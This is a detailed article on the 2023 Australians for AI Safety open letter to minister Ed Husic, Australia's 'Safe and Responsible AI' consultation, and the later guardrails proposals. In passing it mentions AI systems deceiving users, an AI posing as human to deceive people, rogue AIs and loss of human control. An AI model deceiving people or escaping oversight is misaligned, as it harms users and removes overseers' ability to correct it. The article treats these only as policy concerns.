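# The 2023 open letter from Australians for AI Safety on the "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia" discussion paper

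## The government's 2023 consultation and the warnings that came before it

In July 2023 a new coalition called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to Ed Husic, then Australia's Minister for Industry and Science. Husic's department was then consulting the public on how Australia should govern artificial intelligence (AI), using a discussion paper titled "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia". According to the organisers' summary, *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), the signatories wanted Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI, address them alongside known risks, work with other countries on governance and support safety research. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity, supported the coalition, and its chief executive, Greg Sadler, was the coalition's spokesperson.

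In this debate, a catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian government, said of extinction, "No survivors, no recovery, no second act," in a lecture reported in Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026).

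The third term is frontier model, which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the first half of 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. Unlike a spam filter, which does one job, a general-purpose model like GPT-4 can draft a contract, write computer code or answer a medical question, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it.

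### The open letters of March and May 2023

GPT-4 was also the benchmark in the first of the year's big public warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly. They objected that developers were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded Mila, signed it on 29 March with hundreds of others. The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 31,000 signatures.

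Besides extinction, the signatories calling for a pause raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. They wanted governments to set up new regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm caused by AI, and fund technical safety research. The Australian letter later took up the call for research funding.

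The second warning, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and said they hoped to open up discussion.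 The statement is good evidence that many prominent people in the field took extinction seriously, but it contains no argument and doesn't show how AI would cause extinction or how likely that is.

Australian academics immediately disagreed about it. Tim Miller, co-director of a centre for AI and digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Information Age (2023), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that putting AI on the level of nuclear war and pandemics was "ridiculous". He said nuclear war or a pandemic could happen tomorrow, but a superintelligent agent that forms its own goals, takes control of physical resources and decides to destroy humanity was speculative and would somehow have to emerge from advanced text prediction. Miller also suspected a sales pitch, since a company that says its product could outsmart everyone is advertising it. Meanwhile, actual harms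 were falling on poor people and people of colour.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University who had signed the statement, answered that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that nobody regulated AI. No government, he said, would let private companies develop nuclear weapons or "super viruses" for profit without oversight. He wanted regulators to watch for specific dangerous capabilities: hacking, deceiving users, changing their beliefs and making complex plans.

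Miller's objection is mostly about how soon the danger might arrive, and it relied on the limits of mid-2023 models. The complaint about neglected harms does not depend on those limits. It also divided the two sides less than their quarrel suggested. The first footnote of the March letter cites a 2021 paper on bias and misinformation in language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, and Bender was among the most vocal critics of the May statement.

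### The discussion paper

Husic released the discussion paper on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement. In the accompanying announcement, *Safe and responsible AI*, he called safe use of the technology "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with". The announcement mentions new antibiotics and online fraud prevention on one side, and the need for "appropriate safeguards" on the other. Husic also pointed to $41 million in the latest budget for the National AI Centre and a programme to help small and medium businesses adopt AI responsibly.

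A second document, the National Science and Technology Council's *Rapid Response Report: Generative AI*, came out the same day. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other material. According to Information Age, Husic commissioned the report in February and received it in March, so it was finished or nearly finished when the call for a pause appeared. The report divided the risks into three groups: technical, contextual and social, and systemic social and economic. It also raised the concern that a few large companies, most of them American, held most of the resources for generative AI, which left Australia exposed. The council's name is on the report, but the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) claimed the work as its own in its *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI practices Discussion Paper consultation*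 (2023).

When the discussion paper was released, Australia had no law specific to AI. Privacy law, consumer law, competition law and online safety rules each applied to parts of it, and voluntary ethics principles had existed since 2019. The department used the paper to ask where these measures left gaps and what should fill them. The paper excluded several subjects, including national security, intellectual property, effects on the labour market and purely military uses of AI, but AI with both civilian and military uses was in scope.

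The department asked the public 20 questions, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) reprints in full. Three of them were obvious places to raise concerns about catastrophe. Question 2 was about risks that existing regulation did not cover. Question 10 was about whether the government should ban any high-risk applications or technologies completely, and by what criteria. Question 19 was about how a scheme based on levels of risk could apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

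The department set out possible remedies ranging from voluntary to binding. Mellis and Thomas (2023) described each one in *An AI balancing act*, a guide for clients of the law firm MinterEllison. An industry can write its own voluntary code of conduct, which is quick to produce and easy to change. Parliament can instead pass an AI law with penalties, which gives businesses certainty but adapts slowly and may discourage innovation. Co-regulation lies between the two, with industry writing the code and legislation supplying the penalties. The options also included technical standards, impact assessments, controlled settings for experiments, and bans.

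According to Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), the department favoured an approach similar to the European Union's proposed AI Act, with heavier duties for riskier applications. An attachment to the discussion paper contained a draft with three risk levels.

| Level | Kind of impact | Examples | Draft duties |
|---|---|---|---|
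| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations, general customer-service chatbots | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Assessing loan applicants, hiring and evaluating staff, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Fuller self-assessment, points of human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
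| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The most onerous set, including external audits |

The draft assigned risk levels by use, so chatbots appear in two rows of its table. A bot that points shoppers to the returns desk is low risk, and one that directs people to emergency services is medium risk, although the same language model could run both. This approach is sensible for a spam filter but awkward for a frontier model, and question 19 suggests that the department recognised the difficulty.

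The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) first gave the public eight weeks, until 26 July, to respond to its discussion paper, then extended the deadline to 4 August. It received more than 500 submissions, according to the Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* records that they came from members of the public, digital rights groups, universities, industry bodies, law firms, health organisations and government agencies.

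### Whether the paper left out "the main thing"

The campaigners' chief complaint was that the discussion paper left out a major concern. In *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, a media release from the coalition Australians for AI Safety, Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum in Melbourne, called it disappointing that the government could publish 42 pages on AI without mentioning the main thing people were talking about. The charity Good Ancestors Policy was more cautious in *Safe and Responsible AI*, where it feared that the government "may be disregarding" existential and catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit.

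The harms the department named were more immediate, and included deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) that could sway elections, misinformation, chatbots that encourage self-harm, discrimination by algorithms, threats to privacy, and the market power of firms that own large data sets. None of the three law firms' guides, from Sidley, Cornwalls and MinterEllison, mentions any discussion of catastrophe, extinction or frontier models in the paper. The lawyers were writing for business clients and could have skipped such a passage, so the omission is only weak evidence that the paper had none.

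Gradient Institute is an Australian organisation that researches algorithms, audits AI systems and advises on AI policy. Its submission said that certain highly capable "frontier" models created new risks to public safety, and that these were "not acknowledged or addressed in the proposed approach". It also objected to the three risk levels for ordinary applications, saying they did not aim controls at the risks of each particular context. Gradient Institute wanted existing regulators to handle applications under existing law, updated where needed. For frontier models, it wanted international agreements and standards, which Australia would champion and then apply at home, and a government body with enough technical expertise to help write the rules.

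*Submission to government* (2023), which a member of the public wrote with the help of notes from a group called AI Safety Melbourne, went further. It said the department had overlooked "the catastrophic risks of highly capable AI systems" and argued that regulating AI by its uses could not address them. It reasoned that if a model is dangerous because of what it can do, restricting one use leaves the danger in place, so the government should act before and during training. It compared this with human cloning and chemical weapons, where the law restricts development as well as use, and proposed permits for advanced systems and an adjustable cap on the computing power used to train one. The submission states the problem clearly, but it is a weaker check on the campaign than Gradient Institute's submission, because AI safety groups were helping people write submissions like it.

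The complaint was fair about the department's proposed scheme. The top level covered impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", which would include extinction, but the examples given were surgical robots and self-driving cars. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the charity Good Ancestors Policy credited the government's 2024 proposals with acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm, and called them a "substantial increase in maturity" over the 2023 paper.

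The charge is less serious because the extinction statement came out only two days before the paper, too late to be included, although the March letter had been public for about nine weeks. The department had also invited people to tell it which risks it had missed.

### What Husic said in June 2023

On the day of the release, Husic had a chance to address extinction directly on the breakfast television programme Sunrise. The presenter, David Koch, read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence and asked what regulation Australia needed. According to the department's transcript, *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic replied that there was "clearly a community concern" about the technology getting ahead of itself, and that the government wanted to make sure its laws were fit for purpose. When Koch asked what AI could do, Husic mentioned how advanced ChatGPT seemed, then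 brought up Robodebt, the unlawful government scheme that had used a simple algorithm to raise debts against welfare recipients. He said, "We don't want to have those repetitions."

Robodebt was a natural example for an Australian minister because it had recently hurt many people. But it has almost nothing to do with the sentence Koch had read out. The algorithm was crude, and the damage came from officials taking human judgement out of the decisions. Miller's side of the argument would have given a similar answer.

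António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, repeated the warnings on 12 June while presenting a policy brief on misinformation online. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, said that the alarm bells over generative AI were loudest from its developers, who had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. "We must take those warnings seriously," he added. Sadler later cited the United Nations as a body that had "recognised the potential for catastrophic or existential risks". That slightly overstates the remarks, since Guterres was reporting other people's judgement and asking governments to heed it. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, returned to the subject on 18 July, days before the Australian letter, at the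 Council's first debate on AI.

Husic explained his thinking more fully later in June, after meeting Altman in Australia. In the department's transcript, *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, he called disinformation "a big threat" and discussed labels for AI-generated material. He also said he had asked Altman to let Australian scientists work with OpenAI to understand its models, particularly before new generations were released, and that Altman had agreed. People worried about frontier models wanted something close to this early access, though Husic presented it as a way to understand the models and did not mention catastrophe. He said of his general approach, "What I've tried to do is not be an evangelist and not catastrophise." In a podcast interview with The Conversation, he was warmer about the benefits, citing an estimate that AI could add up to $4 trillion to the economy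 by the early 2030s, and again named deepfakes as a genuine concern.

Sadler said in the coalition's media release that Husic "continues to ignore" the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm and had dismissed it as "darkly negative". Australians for AI Safety did not say when or where Husic used the words "darkly negative". They do not appear in either television transcript, or in the article that The Conversation published with its podcast. Mulheron (2023), in a report for the radio programme The Wire, and Dynamic Business' *Aussie AI safety leaders rally for greater regulation and research* both repeated the phrase, but they had it from the coalition's spokesperson, so the attribution rests on the coalition's word. In the two television interviews, Husic talked about Robodebt, disinformation and the quality of ChatGPT's answers, and neither dismissed nor acknowledged the risk of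 extinction.

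## Who wrote the letter, what it asked for and how it was covered

The coalition almost certainly published its letter on Friday 21 July 2023. Mulheron's report for The Wire, which first aired that day, said the letter appeared "today". The organisers used the same word in *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, their post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about human extinction. The post also invited readers to a workshop on Saturday 22 July. The Wire took much of its text from the coalition's media release, which also opens with "today", so the letter could have appeared a day earlier. Either way, it reached Husic less than a week before 26 July, the deadline the organisers were still working to.

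### The four requests

The organisers described the letter in the forum post and the media release, and the account below follows those descriptions rather than the letter's own wording. They listed four requests, in this order:

1. Recognise the catastrophic and existential risks from AI.
2. Address "uncertain but catastrophic risks" alongside other known risks.
3. Work with the global community on international governance, making sure that global agreements are mindful of longer-term risks.
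4. Support research into AI safety, including through more support for the subject in Australian universities.

Husic could have granted the recognition with a few sentences in a speech, but university research needed budget funding and international agreements needed the consent of other governments. The organisers did not mention a sum, a date or a particular treaty in either description, but the charity Good Ancestors Policy said the letter "set out a range of practical actions", so the full text was probably more detailed than the list.

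By using the word "uncertain", the signatories conceded that the disaster they wanted the government to plan for might never happen. They asked the government to address it in the same process it used for harms it could already observe. Jenna Ong, a Canberra community organiser quoted in the Australians for AI Safety media release, said, "I don't know for sure whether AI is an existential risk," but thought common-sense precautions were worthwhile anyway. Sadler said the signatories were not being alarmist and wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix".

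According to Good Ancestors Policy, the signatories also told Husic that Australia would realise the economic potential of advanced AI only if people made the systems ethical. This was a sensible argument to put to an industry minister who had just been talking about antibiotics and small businesses. The coalition repeated it in a submission to an inquiry the following year, presenting safety as a condition for "the economic and social benefits that AI promises" (Australians for AI Safety, 2024).

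### What the media release and the charity added

Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI and machine learning at Deakin University who signed the letter, made several proposals in the media release that were not among the four requests. He wanted AI laboratories to be more open about their work, regulation that required them to be, and more research into how new models work and what they can do. He also said it was "simply not safe or ethical" to release ever more advanced AI before people had the tools to analyse and monitor it. Taken literally, that is a condition on releasing new models, and it is stricter than anything in the organisers' list.

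The coalition also compared Australia with other places in the release. Singapore had recently set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop testing tools, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency was running technical tests on algorithms, and other countries, including the United Kingdom, had proposals for similar laboratories. The coalition said Australia was "yet to propose a national lab of this kind", clearly implying that it should, but did not say what the lab would cost or what powers it would have.

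In its own submission to the consultation, Good Ancestors Policy explicitly asked for a laboratory that would "assess and build safe AI models", which is more ambitious than testing models that companies have already built. The charity also wanted more AI expertise inside government and a legal system that held people accountable for harms caused by AI. It sorted the risks into those already hurting people, such as misinformation and biased algorithms; those that AI would make worse, such as personalised scams; and new ones, such as the misuse of dangerous capabilities or "rogue AIs".

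| Proposal | The letter, as its organisers described it | Media release | Good Ancestors Policy's submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise catastrophic and existential risks | Requested | Repeated | Requested |
| Address them alongside known harms | Requested | Repeated | Requested, with examples |
| International governance | Requested | Repeated | Requested; Australia should help lead |
| Safety research | Requested, for universities | Repeated | Requested, with public funding |
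| Transparency rules for AI laboratories | Not listed | Dazeley's proposal | Not listed |
| National AI laboratory | Not listed | Described as missing | Requested, to assess and build models |
| AI expertise in government | Not listed | Not listed | Requested |
| Legal accountability for harm | Not listed | Not listed | Requested |

Some time after November 2023, Yanni Kyriacos, a signatory who built startups and organised people concerned about AI risk, wrote a template email to politicians describing Australians for AI Safety as a group that had called for "an AI Commission (or similar body)". The organisers did not mention a commission in the forum post or the media release, nor did Good Ancestors Policy in its account of the letter or of its own submission. The letter may have included a commission among its practical actions, but if it had been a main request, at least one of these descriptions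 would probably have included it. Kyriacos may also have had the proposed laboratory in mind, since "or similar body" is loose enough to cover it.

### The organisers and the signatories

Good Ancestors Policy said on its website that Australians for AI Safety had written the letter and that it had "volunteered its support and expertise" to the coalition. But the charity's chief executive was the coalition's spokesperson, and the two contacts in the forum post, Sadler and Alexander Saeri, both had Good Ancestors email addresses. The charity later described a bigger role, saying in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cyber security, that it had been "helping to organise" the coalition. The announcement *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, from the same year, credits Good Ancestors with leading the coordination of a new open letter and a scorecard of election candidates.

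Good Ancestors Policy's *Submission No 18* (2023), sent to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry that October, described the charity as "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". The July media release introduced Sadler only as the coalition's spokesperson, so a journalist relying on it would not have learned that the person calling for recognition of existential risk also ran a charity founded on that concern. The charity set out the connection on its website, and the coalition gave both of Sadler's roles in its 2024 release. The connection does mean that the letter was part of an organised campaign and that the experts who signed it had not come together entirely by themselves.

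The coalition said the signatories were individuals and organisations representing "a cross-section of Australian AI expertise", but its release did not say how many there were. More than 40 experts backed the 2024 submission, but that figure does not show how many signed in 2023. The coalition identified only Dazeley as a signatory in the release. It described Ong and Bridget Loughhead, whose complaint about the 42-page discussion paper drew some attention, as members of the community. Kyriacos also signed, so the signatories were not all academic researchers.

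The campaigners also wanted the letter to help them start conversations. One of them commented under the forum post that it had provided "a vehicle to talk to other experts and government advisors" who were less focused on safety. The same person harshly criticised the government and thought it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical voice in international negotiations if nothing changed. This was far blunter than the "measured approach" Sadler was recommending in public. Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, less than four months later.

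### The workshops

Alongside the letter, Good Ancestors Policy helped people write to the department themselves. It held workshops in cities including Brisbane and Perth, and its online session on 22 July was also open to Australians living overseas. The organisers explained how the consultation worked, presented evidence and arguments about AI risk, and suggested policies. They drew these from two databases, one on global catastrophic risk and one on AI policy, and from experts they knew.

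About 50 people had attended the workshops by the time the letter came out. The organisers reported from feedback that about 75% were likely or very likely to make a submission, and that about 70% would probably not have made one without the workshop. If those percentages hold for all 50, between 22 and 35 people were planning a submission that they would otherwise probably not have written. The department received at least 500 submissions, so these workshops could have accounted for about 7% of them at most. The real share was probably smaller, because the organisers' figures reflect what people said they intended to do, and people who have just enjoyed a workshop tend to overestimate how likely they are to follow through.

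AI Safety Melbourne, a similar group, helped with *Submission to government*, which was finished on 27 July and so benefited from the department's extension. Besides the permits and the cap on computing power, it called for a complete ban on AI impersonating humans unless it was clearly labelled. It argued that people could use impersonation to spread misinformation on a mass scale, and that a powerful AI with aims of its own might pose as a human to deceive us. The ban would thus address a familiar harm and a speculative one together, much as the coalition was asking the government to do. The submission's answer to worries about the economy was weaker. It argued that Australia already accepted bans on less risky activities, so banning high-risk uses of AI was unlikely to do unacceptable damage.

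Good Ancestors Policy said its workshops helped people express their personal beliefs, and there is no reason to doubt the participants' sincerity. But the number of submissions that mentioned extinction partly reflects how well the campaign had organised.

### How the letter differed from the March and May statements

The coalition titled its media release "Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI", although the three documents differed in what they asked for and whom they asked. Some Australians had already joined that call, and InnovationAus covered their support for the March letter in *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4*.

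The March signatories addressed "all AI labs", as quoted by Science Friday, and asked governments to step in only if the labs refused. Besides the six-month minimum and the GPT-4 threshold, they wanted the labs to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts. The May statement had no addressee and proposed no measures. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, its signatories kept it to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. In 2025, the center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also contrasted the statement's aim of establishing a consensus about the risks with the letter's demand for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

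The Australian letter fell between the two. It asked one minister, who was already seeking advice, to do four things. The organisers' descriptions of it mention no threshold or timetable, and it did not ask for a pause. Asking Husic for one would have been odd, since the companies training the largest models were overseas. Leaving it out also made the letter easier to sign. Dazeley's main concern was transparency, and Kyriacos later argued that governments would have to impose a pause, but both could support more research and a seat at international negotiations.

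The three sets of signatories also had different interests. Information Age pointed out that the people who signed in May included Altman and executives from Microsoft and Google, companies that were rushing to put chatbots on the internet. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper on language models, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, bias and pollution. That accusation does not fit a Deakin professor who wants regulators to make the laboratories more transparent. An academic does have a modest interest in a letter that asks for more university research funding, but the letter made that request openly.

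### Press and radio

The campaigner who commented under the forum post reported "a reasonable amount of media attention this morning". Two of the five identifiable pieces of coverage relied heavily on the media release.

Dynamic Business, a publication for small businesses, rewrote the release without adding any reporting and introduced some mistakes. It presented Sadler's allegation about Husic as fact, referring to "the Minister's dismissive attitude". It said Guterres had declared AI an existential threat, when he had been describing what scientists and developers said. It also gave the European centre as an example of what Singapore and the United Kingdom were doing.

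The Wire, a current affairs programme that several radio stations produce together, did more. In *The Dangerous Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Mulheron interviewed Peter Vamplew, an expert in information technology at Federation University, about the growing dangers of AI. The written introduction does not say whether Vamplew had signed the letter. Much of it follows the release, including the comparison with Singapore and the remark about a national laboratory, but Mulheron opened with different dangers, which also worried Husic: new cults, propaganda, fake news and the collapse of trust in the media. Mulheron then concluded that the government, unlike Singapore and the United Kingdom, was not taking catastrophic risks seriously. The evidence for this was thin, since a foundation like Singapore's can develop testing tools without having any view about extinction.

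Mulheron also wrote that the letter called on the government to "regulate the industry", but new domestic regulation is not one of its four requests. In the release, the coalition said only that Husic should take safety seriously "as he moves to regulate the industry", and it was Dazeley who demanded transparency rules. Neither The Wire's written introduction nor the Dynamic Business article included a reply from Husic or from anyone who disagreed with the letter, so the "darkly negative" allegation went unanswered in both.

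Good Ancestors Policy's website lists the other three items. Two are radio segments from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster: an interview on the Drive programme in Canberra and a recording from ABC national radio. The charity does not say who spoke in either. National radio was a bigger platform than a small-business website, and an interview at least gives the presenter a chance to question the campaign's claims. The third item is an article in Guardian Australia. The charity gives no headline or date for it and says only that the newspaper "mentions" Australians for AI Safety, which suggests a passing reference in a story about something else.

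## The request to recognise catastrophic risk and weigh it with known harms

The coalition asked Husic to recognise catastrophic risk from AI and to address it alongside known harms. The two requests make most sense as one, because he could hardly plan for a risk he didn't recognise, and recognising it would do nothing about it if his plans left it out.

### The argument from an uncertain catastrophe

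People who manage risks usually consider both how likely a bad event is and how much damage it would do. That is why people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. By the same reasoning, doubt about whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe should affect how much weight a government gives the possibility, but it doesn't justify ignoring it.

An example helps, though its numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from the letter. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance, over some fixed period, that AI kills 26 million people, roughly the population of Australia in 2023. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

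0.001 × 26,000,000 = 26,000 lives

The figure of 26,000 deaths is an average, based on a 0.1% chance that the disaster kills 26 million people and a 99.9% chance that it kills no one. Using the average puts a remote disaster on the same scale as ordinary ones. An official who would work hard to prevent 26,000 certain deaths has a reason to take the 0.1% chance seriously, even while believing that the disaster almost certainly won't happen. The official can also put a rough value on precautions. A measure that cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.09% would save 2,600 lives on average, and could compete for funding with road safety or hospitals on that basis.

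The 0.1% figure is hard to justify because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas a road safety official can count past crashes. Someone who puts the chance at 1% gets an expected loss of 260,000 lives, and someone who puts it at one in a million gets 26. This 10,000-fold difference comes entirely from a probability that each person more or less chose. For anyone who thinks the probability cannot be estimated, multiplying it by 26 million only makes the result look precise. The same method could also justify worrying about any imaginable disaster, provided it is big enough.

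According to the Australian Government's interim response, some people raised a version of this doubt in their submissions to the consultation. They warned that a risk-based framework would not "accurately and reliably predict and quantify risks" and would miss unpredictable ones, particularly from frontier models.

The objection is a good argument against any particular figure, but it does not show that the right figure is zero. A government that leaves catastrophe out of its plans is in effect using zero. To make a stronger case, the campaigners needed evidence of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which would distinguish it from thousands of other imaginable disasters.

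### Why risk levels can miss a general-purpose model

The Gradient Institute made the best attempt at this in the consultation. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) described how a frontier model could become dangerous, but did not estimate the probability. They separated the risk of using AI in a particular application from the risk of developing it, which is present before anyone has decided what the system is for.

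A regulator who knows what a narrow AI system is used for can foresee most of what could go wrong. Face recognition software, for example, can misidentify people, but it cannot give a patient the wrong explanation of a blood test.

General-purpose models do not have these limits. Developers make them more capable largely by using more computing power in training, and McCalman and colleagues wrote that new abilities then appear suddenly and unpredictably. Some are harmless, such as unscrambling words, but the group also cited research suggesting that language models could already help people make chemical weapons and pandemic-class agents. Developers could not be sure of finding every ability before release, so a user who happened on the right prompt might "awaken" an unknown one.

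The department's draft assigned its three risk levels according to how AI is used, so it did not clearly cover this danger. A shop's chatbot could be labelled low-risk even if its underlying model could help a customer do something dangerous.

McCalman and colleagues thought the levels would work badly for ordinary applications too. A system can have a high risk of discriminating unfairly and a low risk of spreading misinformation, and the regulator cannot tell from a single level which risk to control. Some businesses would therefore pay for safeguards that did not address their actual problem. Others might redesign a product to fall outside the legal definition of AI.

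McCalman and colleagues wanted developers of frontier models to demonstrate before release that a model posed no danger to public safety. Australia already treats other technologies this way. The Therapeutic Goods Administration requires trials before a medicine reaches the public, and the gene technology regulator requires a risk management plan before work on a new genetically modified organism begins. They did not ask for a ban on frontier models, since a model might have no dangerous abilities.

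This is a better answer to the sceptic than the multiplication. A medicines regulator can insist on a trial without knowing the probability that an untested drug will kill people. But the comparison is weaker at the testing stage, because a trial can measure whether patients fall ill, whereas McCalman and colleagues themselves said that testing could not guarantee the absence of a hidden ability. No developer could fully meet the demand, so the regulator would have to decide how much doubt to accept, and would again need to estimate the risk. McCalman and colleagues left that decision to future safety standards.

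### The case against

Digital Rights Watch, an Australian group that campaigns on privacy and other rights online, gave the same consultation nearly the opposite advice. Floreani's (2023) summary of its position in *Submission* included the line "We must not be distracted by far-future hypothetical scenarios". The group thought the government should concentrate on the harm AI was already doing to people. It also regarded much of the hype about AI, both gloomy and optimistic, as serving companies that stood to profit from wide adoption and light regulation.

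Digital Rights Watch wanted a federal human rights charter, a stronger Privacy Act and a ban on real-time facial recognition, and it did not trust companies to regulate themselves. Its domestic law programme was more demanding than the coalition's four requests. It also agreed with the Gradient Institute that the department's risk framework was too crude, though for different reasons.

Tim Miller and other researchers had made much the same complaints in Information Age after the extinction statement, calling such warnings hype.

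It is reasonable to accuse a chief executive who sells a chatbot of hyping catastrophic risk. The accusation is much weaker against the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that wanted to put new burdens on AI companies and warned that badly designed rules could entrench the leading laboratories.

The charge of distraction is harder to dismiss, because it could be right even if the catastrophic risk is real. The coalition's reply was Sadler's remark that safety should be "part of the mix". Rejecting a choice between present and future harms is reasonable when one measure can address both. A requirement to test models before release, for example, could cover both discrimination and help with weapons. But other measures address only one kind of harm. Privacy reform will not stop an engineered virus, and a cap on computing power will not help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan.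 Ministers have limited time and parliament passes a limited number of bills, and the remark leaves open how much priority safety should get.

### From the robots remark to the mandatory guardrails

In November 2023 Husic attended an AI safety summit in Britain and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Lane, a radio presenter, put that warning to him and asked whether it was a problem that the declaration set no policy goals. Husic replied that the summit marked a "seismic shift in thinking around technology", and did not discuss catastrophe. Later, when Lane asked whether Australia would have laws within six months, he said he didn't really think the worry was that "the robots will take over", but that AI-generated misinformation might. He had been discussing that danger since June.

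He was firmer on regulation, saying there was broad agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that companies could not be left to assess themselves. But he gave no date for Australian laws, saying only that he hoped to finish the work "in the very near future". The declaration had changed the government's official wording but put no duty on any company.

The Australian Government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. It had received about 500 submissions, roughly a fifth of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables, according to its notice of the response. One of the guiding principles commits the government to supporting global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI", as well as on high-risk applications and near-term risks to individuals, institutions and vulnerable people.

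That sentence nearly meets both of the coalition's requests, since it recognises a risk to humanity and lists it with harms people were already suffering. However, it appears under the heading of being a trusted international partner, so it describes Australia's diplomacy more than its domestic law. The admission that the existing regulatory framework did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models was more important for domestic law. The Gradient Institute had argued the same six months earlier.

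The government's commitments were weaker than its assessment of the risks. It said it would "consider" mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings, and it recognised "the need to consider specific obligations" for frontier and general-purpose models. Its immediate measures were a voluntary safety standard, talks with industry about voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and a temporary expert advisory group, none of which placed new legal obligations on companies.

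Husic went further on 5 September 2024. The Australian Government's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings* described the current regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It proposed ten legal duties, called guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic said these organisations would have to assess their risks and plan how to manage them, test their systems, be open about how they had done so, and make sure a person could take over from the AI at any moment.

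The paper also dealt with catastrophe more directly than anything the government had published before. According to Good Ancestors Policy, it acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weapons, and discussed loss of control and accidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. At the press conference, Husic gave a more familiar example of high-risk AI, software that discriminates when hiring. But when a journalist asked about human control, he talked about a "kill switch" for systems that did not behave as expected, which differed from his remark about robots ten months earlier.

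The charity supported duties for the developers of frontier models, but argued that applying the same ten guardrails to every model, developer and deployer would regulate some too much and others too little. The Gradient Institute had made a similar complaint about the three risk levels.

The guardrails would have changed what the law required if parliament had enacted them, but in September 2024 they were only a proposal, open for four weeks of consultation. Husic had not decided whether to amend existing laws, pass framework legislation or write an Australian AI Act, and he would not comment on fines or a starting date. Only the voluntary standard took effect immediately. Husic gave a reason to doubt that it would be enough, citing an index in which around 80% of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI but less than a third followed best practice.

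### What became of the guardrails

The guardrails never became law. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) traces what happened to them. In November 2024 a Senate committee chaired by Tony Sheldon, of the governing Labor Party, recommended a single AI Act, but the government put off its decision as an election approached. After the 2025 election, Husic lost his ministry in a contest between party factions. Tim Ayres took over his portfolio, and Andrew Charlton became the assistant minister responsible for AI.

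The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, then recommended pausing the guardrails while officials checked existing laws for gaps. The Gradient Institute (2025) responded by largely repeating its 2023 argument. It objected that the commission was applying conventional principles to advanced AI, which is unconventional because it is general-purpose and nobody can be certain how its abilities will develop.

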